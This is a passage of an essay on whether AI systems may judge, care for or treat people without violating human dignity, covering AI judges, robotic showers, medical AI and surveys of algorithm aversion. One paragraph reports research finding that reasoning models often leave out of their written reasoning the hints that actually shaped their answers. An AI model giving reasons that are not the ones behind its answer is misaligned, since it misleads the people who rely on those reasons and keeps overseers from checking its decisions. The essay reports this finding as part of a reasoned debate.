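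Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in a second article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, that reversible roles also make room for mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. They would keep some judgements for humans even if machines did better by every utilitarian measure.

If a judge must literally be "liable to the same kind of judgement" as the person being judged, many human judges are disqualified. An American judge who decides asylum claims will never have to apply for asylum in the United States, and a sixty-year-old judge can't be tried as a juvenile. So the phrase must mean something weaker, perhaps that the judge lives under the same body of law and could be convicted of some offence. That requirement still separates humans from machines, but it would do little to reassure the asylum seeker.

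Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that reversible roles are a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. One such end is presumably to restrain cruelty, because people who might face a punishment themselves have a reason not to make it savage. Suppose a parliament hands theft trials to software that also tries members of parliament who steal. The members who chose the software then have the same reason for restraint. In this respect, the arrangement is more reversible than an asylum court, but the software deciding each case has no fellow feeling for the person it judges.

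Mercy is harder to assess because people disagree about whether courts should show it. Kant thought they almost never should. He also rejected equity, the practice of departing from a legal rule where it would cause injustice, as "a mute divinity that must not be heard". Tasioulas defends both, but points out that legal rules can contain mercy. Sentencing guidelines can count an offender's repentance in their favour, for example, and software could apply a rule like that.

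A machine could in principle learn to recognise any good reasons for sparing one offender and not another, and mercy without such reasons looks a lot like favouritism. Defenders of human mercy might answer that mercy matters because of who gives it, and that it means little from something that could never need mercy itself. I find this plausible for private forgiveness, but a court's mercy is valuable to the offender mostly because it shortens the sentence.

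### Answering for the verdict

Tasioulas's own argument is that a judge commits herself to following the law, to making her decisions match it, and to a particular verdict as what the law requires in the case. Because she could refuse any of these commitments, she can take responsibility for the verdict, and the losing side can hold her responsible for it. A litigant may value this even while thinking that she got the case badly wrong. Tasioulas argues that software can't take responsibility for a verdict, even if its workings are completely transparent, because it can't commit itself to anything.

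Tasioulas cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that the offenders she worked with preferred a human judge to an algorithm even when they knew the human might make more errors. Dhami disagrees with them, but Tasioulas thinks they were right to value having a fellow human judge their conduct and take responsibility for the decision, though he leaves open how much this is worth.

Ibrahim Diallo was dismissed from his job, and his own manager couldn't explain why. Diallo described the message that led to his dismissal as "soulless and written in red". Nobody had decided to dismiss him, so nobody could defend the dismissal to him or admit that it was wrong.

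But Diallo didn't need a human to have made the decision. An explanation existed all along, and the company restored his contractual rights once his manager found it. A manager with the authority to stop the process and find out the reason on the first day would have spared him almost all of the trouble. Diallo himself asked for a remedy, saying that "there needs to be a way for humans to take over" when a machine makes a mistake. Human managers also dismiss people without good reason. Stahl and his co-authors add that Australian employees who claimed unfair dismissal between 2001 and 2015 won 47% to 48% of the time, when AI probably had little to do with dismissals. Those employees were protected because they could challenge the decision and make the employer answer for it.

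An institution can arguably answer for its software, because humans choose the system, the data and the uses, so there is always somebody to hold responsible. Tasioulas calls this "a vitally important point" but replies that the responsibility is of a different kind. An official who buys a sentencing system answers for it in a general way to everyone it affects, while a judge answers to a particular defendant for a particular sentence.

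That difference is real, but many human verdicts don't offer the more personal kind either. Tamez and Symons (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, concede that jury deliberations are a black box, but say that we can at least locate responsibility for the decision in an individual. It's difficult to see which individual that would be, since twelve people vote in private and give no reasons, and the man they convict can't ask any of them to explain. An appeal court judge does give reasons, but is much further removed than a juror from the life of the average defendant. Juries therefore do better than judges on reversible roles but worse on answering for the verdict. If rightful judgement needs both in full, hardly any human court qualifies. If less is enough, a ministry that explains its software's decisions, hears complaints and corrects mistakes may be answerable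 enough.

### The dignity of the judge

Tamez and Symons are mainly concerned with judges themselves. In their view, technology doesn't affect anyone's intrinsic dignity, but it can lower the standing that comes with an office. A judge earns this standing partly by giving reasons. If she relies on a risk score that nobody can explain, she becomes an overseer of a machine's output. If she rejects the score, she may look defensive or irrational. Software also can't replace what they call "collegial pushback", where a trusted colleague argues with the judge until she reconsiders. They think courts can still use AI, but they want its outputs to be explainable and the final decision left to the judge.

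This is a reason to be careful with such tools, but the defendant has no obvious claim to a judge with undiminished prestige. Prestige can also protect bad work. Tasioulas reports a study of the American asylum system, made famous by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, although cases were assigned at random. An applicant assigned to the first judge would have little reason to put the court's standing ahead of a fair decision.

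Tamez and Symons discuss the objection that fairer outcomes would justify some loss of judicial status. They answer that the benefits so far are too small and that current tools tie judges to a single theory of punishment. Neither answer would hold if the tools improved.

Susienka also worries about the effect on society. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on a man has an occasion to ask whether the law is right, and citizens who hand such decisions to machines may stop asking. This seems to me the better of the two arguments, because it would still apply to a perfectly accurate machine. But it describes a loss to society and doesn't show that the man would suffer an indignity.

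### "Evaluate the result, not the process"

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) rejects the second premise. He proposes a contest in which a program and, say, ten average human performers do the same tasks, and a panel of experts rates the work without knowing who did it. Under what he calls the "Ordinary Schlub Criterion", a program that does at least as well as the average human is good enough to replace one. When the task is applying the law, the panel should judge whose written opinions are most persuasive. Once software consistently persuades judges as an assistant, he argues, it should decide cases itself. In a passage that Tasioulas quotes, Volokh says that a human judge's oath and sense of responsibility are valuable only as means to fair, sound and efficient results.

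Tasioulas objects that most of us want to choose our own life partner even if a benevolent parent would choose better. The example shows that how a decision is made can matter in itself. It doesn't help much with courts, because the value in the example lies in making one's own choice, and a defendant doesn't choose the sentence whether the judge is a human or a machine. A closer example would be a thief recorded by a dozen cameras. A court owes him a hearing even if nothing he says could change the verdict. This example also counts against Volokh, but a machine could give the thief a hearing.

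Volokh himself keeps some role for process, since he expects that AI judges would need to write explanatory opinions to be credible. He says these opinions would give reasons supporting the decision, not explain why the machine reached it. Tasioulas compares such reasons to fool's gold, because if a criminal sentence resulted from a correlation in the data and the software added legal reasons afterwards, the sentence would match the law only by coincidence.

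### What language models do with legal cases

Tasioulas developed his argument from a 2021 lecture, and the machines he describes are mostly classifiers, including one that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture. He could say then that no AI had passed anything like Volokh's test. Language models are now much closer to passing it, since they can read the evidence, apply a statute to it, respond to each side's arguments and write a full opinion.

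In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an invented war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the human judges were swayed by sympathy but not by precedent. Telling the model to behave more like a human judge made no real difference. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 followed the law in every version of a different case, while human judges did so about half the time.

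Each side can use these results. The models did better than the judges if the law should decide cases, but they missed something the judges noticed if a judge should sometimes respond to the person in front of her. The sympathetic details in the war crimes case weren't legally relevant, though, so the judges' response to them could be called compassion or bias. The results still count against the idea that a machine can't follow legal reasoning well enough to judge.

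The reasons a model gives may not be the ones that led to its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked for cases where a model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, but the finding supports Tasioulas's suspicion. He acknowledges that human judges also rationalise their decisions, but answers that a human judge at least *could* live up to the ideal, which makes it reasonable to hope. That hope has some value, but not much for a defendant whose judge decided first and found the reasons afterwards.

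So the third premise needs splitting up. It's still true that machines aren't liable to the same judgement, because a language model can't be imprisoned and deleting one may not be a punishment. It's only partly true that they can't answer for a verdict. A model can respond to a defendant's questions for hours and correct the verdict if he points out a mistake, but it has no career or conscience at stake. Whether it understands what it is imposing depends on disputed questions about machine minds, which better legal opinions won't settle. Stern (2024), a judge on the Court of Appeal of New South Wales, reports in *Commentary on John Tasioulas* a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI should not replace judges, at least for now.

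Susienka expects that even the newer AI agents won't be capable of moral responsibility, and adds that if they were, they would still lack the obligations that humans have to one another. Tasioulas similarly values the "reciprocity" between judges and citizens who all guide themselves by the same law, partly as members of one political community and partly as human beings. If no improvement in a machine's abilities could qualify it to judge people, the objection now rests on whether the judge belongs to the same group as the person judged. International courts suggest that this group need not be a country, since their judges often come from places the defendant has never visited. The remaining candidate is the human species. Perhaps only humans may judge humans, but this version of the argument assumes that claim and gives someone who doubts it no further reason to believe it.

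### Some test cases

Suppose sentencing software always agrees with an excellent judge. Two defendants commit the same crime, and each gets four years with the same written reasons. The judge sentenced one and the software sentenced the other, but neither defendant knows which. Susienka would say that the software's defendant has suffered an indignity. People can be wronged without finding out, as when a friend betrays a secret and nobody ever mentions it. We can still ask how bad the indignity is. If the judge were instead likely to add six months by mistake, I suspect most defendants would choose the software. The offenders Dhami studied may be an exception, though Tasioulas doesn't report that anyone asked them how many extra months they would accept to have a human judge.

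**A human who reads out the machine's verdict.** The judge in this case understands prison and could be sent there herself, but she announces whatever the software says. Susienka holds that this isn't enough, because someone who merely reports a conclusion without endorsing it hasn't taken responsibility for it. That seems right, but the officer in (b), who may not depart from the points table, also merely reports a conclusion. If anyone judged the applicant, it was the people who wrote the table, and the same people wrote it in (c). So the argument doesn't explain why (c) is worse than (b), unless the officer endorses the table and would refuse to apply it if it were unjust. Whether a human reviewer can satisfy the objection depends on similar details. The answer affects the legal right to a human decision, and Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, describes how that right spread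 from European law.

Schools can allocate places by lottery without insulting anybody, even though a lottery has no understanding, nothing at stake and no accountability. Deciding guilt by lottery would be an outrage, because guilt depends on what someone did and a lottery takes no account of that. Software that weighs the evidence takes account of what the person did, so the same objection doesn't automatically apply. The asylum figures show that outcomes there also depend in large part on the random allocation of cases, even though every applicant gets a human judge.

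The lottery example also helps with a problem for the whole argument. If a machine can't judge, then a man sentenced by software hasn't been judged at all, and so he hasn't been wrongly judged, just as a roof tile that falls on someone may injure him but doesn't pass an unfair verdict on him. The best answer is that the court has wronged him by punishing him without judging him. It locked him up although nobody had concluded that he deserved it, which is also what would be wrong with deciding guilt by lottery. This answer depends on the fact that punishment is only legitimate as the result of a judgement, so it doesn't extend to a tax bill or a loan, where nobody needed to judge the person in the first place. It also directs the complaint at the court, which might reply that its officials judged in advance what anyone who did such a thing would deserve, and used the software to apply that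 judgement.

The dignity objection is probably most familiar from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Peter Asaro, a leading opponent of these weapons, writes that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life". Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, explains the thought behind this with the example of a derelict university building full of rats that carry a lethal disease. Nobody would mind if the university sent in a robot to kill the rats. Sending a robot to kill people seems to treat them as vermin too, and so to express contempt for them, even if it hits the same targets as a soldier would.

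Soldiers normally shoot an enemy because he is fighting for the other side, not because he deserves to die. So if a machine's decision to kill is an indignity, the reason can't be that only humans may decide what people deserve. Susienka's idea that someone should bear the weight of a grave decision fits the case better.

Kahn accepts that such weapons raise a concern about dignity, but he doesn't think this concern always counts against them. He imagines an officer in a just war who has to capture a position. Her soldiers would probably fail to spare civilians, but she has advanced weapons that could reliably tell civilians from fighters. Kahn thinks respect for human dignity permits her to use the weapons, and requires it if capturing the position would also prevent mass atrocities. He thinks this holds even if her soldiers are well behaved, as long as the machines are better at sparing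 civilians. In his view, the weapons may express contempt for enemy fighters, but failing to protect civilians is a worse violation.

The same reasoning could apply to courts. If human judges convicted many more innocent people than software did, a concern for dignity might favour the software. Courts have options that the officer lacks, such as better training, more judges and appeals. Susienka also notes that their decisions are rarely as urgent as those in war. But delay can also be unjust. Tasioulas mentions backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. If machines don't judge their cases, some of the people waiting may get no judgment for years.

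### Whether people reason this way

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray report nine studies on driving, law, medicine and war. Participants disliked letting machines make moral decisions in all four areas, even when the decisions turned out well. Their dislike was linked to the belief that machines can't fully think or feel. It weakened somewhat when a machine seemed more expert or more capable of feeling, or when it only advised a human, but it was hard to remove.

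This is roughly how ordinary people express the part of the argument about understanding. But "can't fully think" is also a doubt about competence, and someone told that a machine's decision turned out well may still expect it to make a mistake next time. The statistical link between beliefs about machine minds and the aversion also doesn't prove that the beliefs cause it. Someone who already dislikes the idea of a robot judge might, for that reason, deny that it has feelings.

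Johanna Jauernig, Matthias Uhl and Gari Walkowitz came closer to separating the preference for a human from the preference for discretion in *People Prefer Moral Discretion to Algorithms* (2022). In experiments with real money at stake, people preferred a human with discretion (a) to an algorithm that rigidly applied fairness principles that humans had chosen (c). In a second study, the researchers found that people valued a human's freedom to depart from the principles, rather than a human decision-maker as such. If people believed that only a human may judge a human, they should have wanted a human even without that freedom (b). However, dividing money fairly is a much smaller matter than sending someone to prison, and people may care more about who decides when the decision is a verdict on them.

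The experiments on John Smith's hearing also fit the argument poorly. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John accounted for little of the fairness gap, and a cursory human review was enough to close it. Susienka considers the judge who just reads out the verdict inadequate, but the participants seem to have been satisfied with a reviewer who did little more.

The offenders Dhami studied, unlike nearly everyone in these experiments, had real experience of the criminal justice system. She summed up their view as "they want that human touch". They might have meant a judge who understands them or one who has to answer for the sentence, or they might have hoped for someone they could persuade.

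## Being cared for or medically treated by a machine

The offenders Dhami worked with wanted a "human touch" from their judges. Much of the work in a care home involves physically touching people, but a machine that bathes a resident isn't judging her, so the argument that only a human may judge a human doesn't apply. People who find robot care undignified usually worry instead that it will take away human company, trick people into feeling cared for, or handle them like objects. Medicine raises both kinds of objection because it includes assessments, such as diagnoses, as well as treatment, such as operations.

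### Help with washing

Suppose a woman of 86 lives in a care home. Her mind is clear, but because of arthritis she can't undress, reach her feet or stand safely in a shower. Every morning a care worker spends twenty minutes undressing, washing and drying her. She finds this embarrassing, especially when the worker is new.

Suppose a care home is considering a robotic shower for a resident who needs help washing. *A robotic shower system* (Klein and Schlömer, 2017) describes such a machine from a European research project. A motorised chair lowers the user into place and a soft robotic arm washes her, while she controls the system by voice, gesture or remote control. If the machine could also help the resident undress, nobody would have to see her naked, and she could shower whenever she liked, for as long as she liked. But the care worker who now helps her wash may be the only person who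 talks to her all day, and she could lose that conversation.

Professional caregivers told Klein and Schlömer that when they wash someone, they also talk to the person, encourage her to do what she still can, such as washing her own face, and check her skin for the first signs of pressure sores. One caregiver had heard from friends in home care that clients would rather talk for five minutes than have their backs washed.

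When a care worker washes a resident, they also talk, and the two can be considered separately. Whether a machine that does the washing is good for the resident depends mostly on what the home does with the time it saves. If the care worker spends those twenty minutes having coffee with her and checking her skin, she loses little, and nobody has to see her naked while she is washed. If the home employs fewer care workers instead, she loses her conversation for the day.

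### The case against robot carers

In *In the hands of machines?* (2006), the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow expected care homes to cut staff. Staff made up 75% to 80% of the running costs of Australian homes for people with high needs, so managers would be under pressure to replace them with robots, whatever the designers intended. Older people who lived alone already spent over 79% of their waking time by themselves. The Sparrows had doubts even about robot vacuum cleaners, because cleaners are often among the few people who talk to residents.

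Sparrow and Sparrow accept that robots could improve care by helping to lift and turn bedridden people, if the hours of human care stayed the same, but they doubt that this will happen. Their objection is a prediction about what managers will do, and a rule against cutting staff hours when a machine is introduced would largely answer it.

Loneliness is also not obviously an indignity. A resident whose only daughter moves to New Zealand may be very lonely even though nobody has failed to respect her. Her loneliness becomes a matter of dignity when people who owe her attention decide that someone like her can do without it. Sparrow and Sparrow think that people who are enthusiastic about care robots often show this attitude, since they treat old people as a problem for engineers to solve.

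Their second argument is about deception. Robots can only simulate affection, they say, so a resident who feels loved by one is mistaken. Most of us want to have friends, not just to believe that we have them, which is why few people would move into a machine that gave them a perfect but illusory life. Anyone who tries to deceive the resident to make her happy treats her as an object to manipulate, which violates Kant's duty to respect others as ends in themselves.

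This is much more clearly a dignity argument, because it would apply even if the deceived resident were happier and perfectly safe. It applies to companions such as Paro, a robotic baby seal that responds to sound and touch, but only when users are mistaken about what they are stroking. It doesn't apply to the shower, because the chair and robotic arm don't simulate affection. A resident can also enjoy Paro while knowing what it is, as she might cry over a novel. Sparrow and Sparrow reply that such pleasure is like that of an interesting view from the window, which is nice but a poor substitute for company.

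In 2006, critics of care robots could also point out that no robot kept a normal adult interested for more than a few hours. Language models can now keep up a conversation for months, which makes boredom less likely and deception a more serious worry.

Their third argument concerns recognition. If the resident wants her chair by the window and a cleaner moves it, another human has given weight to her wishes. A robot that moves the chair does what she wants, but she may not experience this as exercising her autonomy, because nobody has acknowledged her. In a later article, *Robots in aged care*, Robert Sparrow argues that people cared for by robots would lack recognition and respect even if they were content.

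The difficulty is that most adults do many things without anyone's acknowledgement and feel more autonomous for it. Someone who turns on her own shower, for example, doesn't miss being recognised while she does it. Recognition seems to matter most when she has to ask somebody for help, and the machine is meant to reduce how often she has to ask.

### Dignity on both sides

Sharkey (2014), in *Robots and Human Dignity*, begins with humans who give bad care. In 2012 the BBC showed hidden-camera footage of Maria Worroll, a care home resident with Alzheimer's disease and arthritis, whose carers washed her without speaking to her, moved her roughly and slapped her. In another case, 106 different carers visited a man with dementia in the last year of his life, and his wife said that this stream of strangers violated his right to dignity. There was no shortage of human touch in either case. (English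 inspectors found at about that time that roughly 90% of people receiving care were treated with dignity and respect.)

To work out what robots would change, Sharkey uses the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capability approach. Nussbaum focuses on what people are actually able to do and be, and argues that a life worthy of human dignity requires a minimum level of ten capabilities, including bodily health, play and affiliation. Affiliation has two parts: living with other people and taking part in social life, and having the social conditions for self-respect and freedom from humiliation. The shower could improve the second part for the resident while damaging the first. It could also damage the second, for example if it moved her about like an object.

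Nussbaum requires a minimum of every capability, so having plenty of one can't make up for too little of another. By this standard, a care home fails a resident if it spares her embarrassment but leaves her alone all day, or if it gives her plenty of company but humiliates her every morning. The standard doesn't settle which capability a home should put first if it can't afford to provide enough of both.

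Nussbaum also warns of adaptive preferences, meaning that people learn to want what they think they can get. A resident may say she doesn't mind the care worker seeing her naked because she has resigned herself to it, or that she is happy with a machine because she has given up hoping for visitors. This complicates the test that Sparrow and Sparrow propose, a deliberative poll in which a representative group of older people question roboticists and their critics at length before voting. Sparrow and Sparrow partly guard against the problem by insisting that the choice must not be between a robot and nothing.

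*The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* (Felber, Pageau and colleagues, 2021) defends the use of machines more strongly. It distinguishes self-respect from the respect that others show a person, and points out that adults usually protect their self-respect by washing, dressing and using the toilet alone. A machine, as a tool, lets people keep these activities private when a human helper would make them public. The paper would leave meals, hairdressing and medical examinations to humans, because people value company in those situations. It also recommends that a washing robot shouldn't look human, since people feel more observed by machines that do, and that users should always be able to stop it.

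This reply is convincing for our resident. Her embarrassment, like Ibrahim Diallo's humiliation, depends on somebody watching, so the machine's main attraction is that no human is present. Felber and her co-authors admit that the argument fails if washing is the only human care someone gets, because the machine would then isolate her. They also accept that a person with dementia might be unable to operate the machine and might feel that it was treating her like an object.

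Needing help from other people is not undignified. Many disabled people have had help with washing all their lives, and someone who chats and jokes with a trusted carer in the bath has lost nothing that matters. A machine that washes people supports dignity by giving care home residents a choice, and a home that made everyone use it would take that choice away.

### People who have used the machines

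Klein and Schlömer held focus groups in Germany with 14 older people and 9 professional caregivers, who had seen pictures and a mock-up of the shower but not used it. Some of the older people preferred the machine for privacy and independence, while others wanted a human. In three of the four groups, participants used stickers to mark which of seven values mattered most to them. The older people gave 9 of their 30 stickers to autonomy, 7 to "self-conception" and 3 to safety. The caregivers gave 8 of their 27 to safety, 8 to autonomy and none to self-conception.

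These numbers are tiny, and the older people insisted in discussion that the shower had to be safe. They also meant fairly modest things by "self-conception", such as being able to work the controls and not having equipment that looks like a hospital's. Still, the care workers gave self-conception no stickers, even though a shower that marks its user as an invalid could reasonably bother someone who cares about her dignity.

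In 2011, a Danish centre for older people installed a robot bathtub that encloses bathers from the neck down and soaps and rinses them. Eight people described their experience of it in *Attitudes to a robot bathtub in Danish elder care*, by Beedholm, Frederiksen and colleagues. The regional manager said that citizens "love it". A worker from another centre had written to the local newspaper that the tub was impersonal and degrading. Of the two bathers in the study, one thought it was lovely but wished she could use her own soap, and the other gave up after two baths because it only sprayed water and left him damp.

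The objection that the tub was degrading came from someone who didn't have to bathe in it. This is the reverse of uniqueness neglect, which made people resist medical machines for themselves but not for strangers. Two bathers are too few to generalize from, and staff helped to choose them. The Danish tub is also a poor test of the argument from independence, because one or two caregivers still had to undress and dry the bather, and the controls were out of the bather's reach. After considering how residents were bathed at the time, one nurse decided she would rather have the tub.

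Bäccman, Bergkvist and Kristensson interviewed residents and staff in Sweden before a robotic shower arrived and again four or five months afterwards (*Elderly and care personnel's user experiences of a robotic shower*, 2020). The residents found the shower empowering. In *Digital assistive technology in health and elderly care* (2020), two of the researchers add that staff thought the residents remained dependent because they still needed help. The residents knew this but regarded the help as mere assistance.

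People who live at home also travel to the facility every week, some by electric wheelchair, to use the shower instead of having care workers wash them in their own bathrooms. The trouble they take is better evidence of their preference than a survey answer, but they may also enjoy the outing, and we learn little from it about people who tried the shower and disliked it. Medical Xpress' *Increased independence and integrity with an intelligent shower* (2019) quotes Bergkvist's suggestion that the shower may be worth more to residents than social contact in such an intimate situation. That seems plausible only for the twenty minutes of the wash.

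### European surveys on care robots

In 2012, 60% of EU citizens wanted robots banned from caring for children, the elderly and disabled people, which Robohub's *Europeans' attitudes towards robots* described as "outright opposition". More recent surveys have covered particular tasks and worries. For one of them, Laura Aymerich-Franch and Emilia Gómez at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, asked 1,092 EU citizens about 26 things that a social robot might do in health care (*Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU*, 2024). Most people had a fairly positive view of robots. They were most negative about triage, in which a robot decides whose symptoms are most urgent, and about robots that refuse people entry to a building, for instance because they have a fever. Knowledge4Policy's *Paper on public perception of robots in healthcare*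 (2024) adds that people disliked the idea of robots touching patients to comfort them, and preferred robots that assist a nurse or doctor to robots that replace one.

Triage and refusing entry are closer to judging people than to caring for them. Triage, like allocating daycare places, ranks one person's claim above another's. Objections to machine triage could therefore be about dignity, but they could also be about safety, since a mistake can kill someone. Safety is a weaker explanation for objections to machines refusing entry, because being turned away at the door is usually much less dangerous. People may dislike being ordered about by a machine. The dislike of comforting touch is also harder to explain by fear of injury, since comforting someone takes less force than lifting them out of bed. It fits Sparrow and Sparrow's complaint that a machine can only imitate concern, though respondents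 could also have found the idea creepy.

Respondents were less willing to accept robot carers for people who seemed more vulnerable. Defenders of the dignity objection can say that vulnerable people are easier to deceive and less able to protest when treated as objects. But vulnerable people are also easier to injure and less able to call for help, so respondents may have been worried about safety. The survey also found that religious respondents tended to be more afraid of robots. This might reflect a belief in God-given human dignity, but fear of robots is not itself a dignity objection.

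The European surveys on algorithms never offered dignity as an answer. A Swiss one on care robots did. Ruf, Lehmann and Misoch, in *Ethical Concerns of the General Public regarding the Use of Robots*, asked 188 people between January 2019 and December 2020 how far they agreed with seven concerns about using robots to help care for older adults, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree):

| Concern | Average |
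|---|---|
| Less human contact | 4.4 |
| Problems with sensitive data | 4.0 |
| Job losses | 3.6 |
| Violated privacy | 3.5 |
| Deception | 3.3 |
| Violated dignity | 3.2 |
| Restricted self-determination | 3.2 |

Some 76.5% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that older people might have less human contact, while fewer than half agreed that robots might violate their dignity. This counts against the idea that dignity is people's main worry about care robots. Respondents who think it undignified to leave an old woman alone with a machine might have expressed this under "human contact", but they could have agreed with both statements, and many people didn't.

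The sample wasn't representative. Two thirds of respondents had a university-level education or similar, and over 80% were interested in technology. The average age was about 66, but only four of those who answered lived in a care or retirement home. People who had already encountered a robot were less worried about human contact (4.1 against 4.6). They were also slightly less worried about dignity (3.0 against 3.3), but that difference could be due to chance. Respondents didn't see a robot during the survey, so they may have imagined machines as different as a bathtub and an android.

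### Surgery

Unlike someone being washed, a patient under general anaesthetic can't talk to the surgeon, feel embarrassed or mistake a machine for a friend, so we might expect any remaining objection to be about safety. In March 2017 Eurobarometer asked 27,901 people in the EU how they would feel about having a robot operate on them. Torrent-Sellens, Jiménez-Zarco and Saigí-Rubió (2021), in *Do People Trust in Robot-Assisted Surgery?*, analysed the answers of 26,592 of them. People who had used robots were somewhat more positive. Women's odds of feeling positive were about 31% lower than men's when their other answers were the same.

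The three researchers also conclude that people with better attitudes towards robots trusted them less in surgery. This would be very strange, and they may have misread the scale. They don't say whether a high number meant a good or a bad attitude. Eurobarometer usually lists the most positive answer first. If the researchers kept that numbering, a high number meant a bad attitude, and their result shows that people who like robots are happier to have one operate on them.

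The model accounted for only 16.6% of the variation in answers, and none of its variables concerned dignity. Dignity objections could explain some of the rest, as could an ordinary fear of surgery. Some respondents may also have pictured a robot acting alone, although a human surgeon controls most surgical robots.

*People's Attitudes Towards the Use of Robots in the Social Services* (2021) used the same 2017 survey to study attitudes to robots in welfare services, such as robots that assist frail people or keep them company. People's characteristics and their beliefs about the technology, such as whether it is useful, helped explain their attitudes, but their country's wealth, high-technology exports and number of mobile phone subscriptions did not. Europeans therefore don't seem to reject care robots simply because they live in less technologically advanced countries, but the analysis can't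 show whether their reasons concern dignity.

### A right to refuse medical AI

Suppose the resident's doctor wants an AI system to examine her hip and recommend a treatment. In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020), Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that she should be entitled to refuse. Their reasons are that doctors help patients form and act on their own preferences and values, that AI systems can be biased and opaque, and that patients can have rational concerns about how AI will affect society if health services come to rely on it.

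The reason about values is the closest to dignity, while bias and opacity are complaints of a different kind. A doctor who talks to the resident may learn that she cares less about walking far than about avoiding a long hospital stay away from her sister. A plan that ignores this deals with her hip but disregards her as a person. But a language model can also ask what matters to her, perhaps at greater length than a doctor who has ten minutes, and one participant in the medical vignette study felt respected by an app's questions.

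The right to refuse AI doesn't depend, however, on whether the patient has a good objection. Adults may already refuse an operation that would save their lives, and respecting their dignity includes letting them make choices that others think foolish. Refusing AI demands more of other people than refusing an operation, because a human then has to do the work. If software one day reads nearly every scan, a hospital will have to decide how many radiologists to keep for the patients who refuse.

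Ploug, Holm and two colleagues then asked what Danes want from medical AI, in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). In their experiment, 1,027 adults repeatedly chose between AI systems for hospitals that differed in six respects, and the researchers calculated from these choices how much weight each respect carried:

| What differed | Share of total weight |
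|---|---|
| Whether a doctor has final responsibility | 46.8% |
| How well the system explains its decision | 27.3% |
| Whether anyone has tested it for discrimination | 14.8% |
| Accuracy, type of decision and severity of the disease, together | 11.1% |

If people wanted a doctor only because they feared mistakes, accuracy should have counted for far more. The result fits Tasioulas's view that people value having someone who can answer for a decision. It also fits a more practical hope that a responsible doctor will catch the machine's errors, or at least be someone to complain to. The weights also depend on the options in the study. Accuracy would probably have mattered much more if some of the systems had been wrong half the time.

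*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025), by Felix Busch and colleagues, reports broadly similar results from a much larger survey of actual patients. In 2023, 13,806 patients responded at 74 hospitals in 43 countries, many of them outside Europe. A majority (57.6%) had a positive view of AI in health care, but 72.9% preferred doctors to lead decisions, and 70.2% preferred explainable AI even if it was slightly less accurate. Patients in poor health were more negative about medical AI than healthier ones.

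Patients who would accept slightly less accurate care to have a doctor in charge want something besides safety, if they took the question literally. Some may have doubted that a doctor's involvement would make the decision less accurate. Most of these patients were also happy for the doctor to use AI, so few of them can have thought a machine's involvement is degrading in itself. Loneliness doesn't explain their answers well either, because a doctor can take responsibility for a diagnosis without spending much time with the patient.

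## Whether the resistance comes from dignity or from other causes

The patients who wanted a doctor in charge could have had several reasons, as could nearly everyone in the surveys and experiments discussed so far. Psychologists call the general pattern algorithm aversion, a preference for human over machine judgement even when the machine performs as well or better. A 2015 paper popularised the term but used it more narrowly. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), that paper found people less forgiving of a machine's mistakes than of a human's, while a well-known 2019 paper reported "algorithm appreciation", a preference for advice from a machine. Both terms apply whatever people's reasons are.

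Suppose the job applicant had been able to choose between the officer and the software, and picked the officer. Perhaps she expected the software to make more mistakes, or had never dealt with anything like it. Perhaps officers have always made these decisions and she saw no reason to change that. She might distrust the agency and think that an officer would refuse to do things that software would do without hesitation. She might hope that an officer would overlook her three years out of work. Or she might think that a machine has no business judging her. Each explanation predicts that the preference for a human will weaken under different conditions:

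| Explanation | When the preference should weaken |
|---|---|
| Expected errors | People believe that the machine is as accurate as the human |
| Unfamiliarity | People have used such systems |
| Attachment to the present arrangement | A machine already makes the decision |
| Distrust of whoever runs the system | Someone they trust runs it |
| Hope for leniency | The human can't bend the rules, or is likely to be harsh |
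| Dignity | The decision doesn't judge anybody |

If people prefer human decision-makers because of dignity, they should still prefer them after learning that the machine is just as accurate. The preference should be strongest when the decision is about someone's character or merit. It also shouldn't depend on the result, because if it is wrong for a machine to judge an applicant, it is wrong even when the machine gives her the job. Dignity can combine with other causes, and someone with a sincere dignity objection may still give it up for a cheaper loan.

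### When both are equally accurate

Bambauer and Risch, in *Worse Than Human?*, gave each of 3,971 Americans one of four stories, in which the reader was competing for a coffee shop's gift card, applying for a $20,000 car loan, contesting a traffic fine, or applying to join the trial of a promising drug. They randomly assigned each reader a human or an algorithm to make the decision, described the accuracy, price and speed of both, and let the reader switch.

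When price and speed were equal and readers knew nothing about accuracy, 65% chose the human. The share was 60% when both deciders were "fairly accurate" and 64% when both were "fairly inaccurate". Information that the two were about equally good therefore made little difference, as the dignity explanation predicts. (Overall, 52% chose the algorithm, but it was cheaper in half the cases, faster in half, and never dearer or slower, so this total isn't a fair comparison.)

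But people gave up the preference for small gains in time or money. When accuracy was unknown, 65% chose the algorithm if it was faster (an answer in two hours instead of five days) or cheaper (for example, a fine of $200 instead of $300). If most of these people had a dignity objection, it wasn't a strong one.

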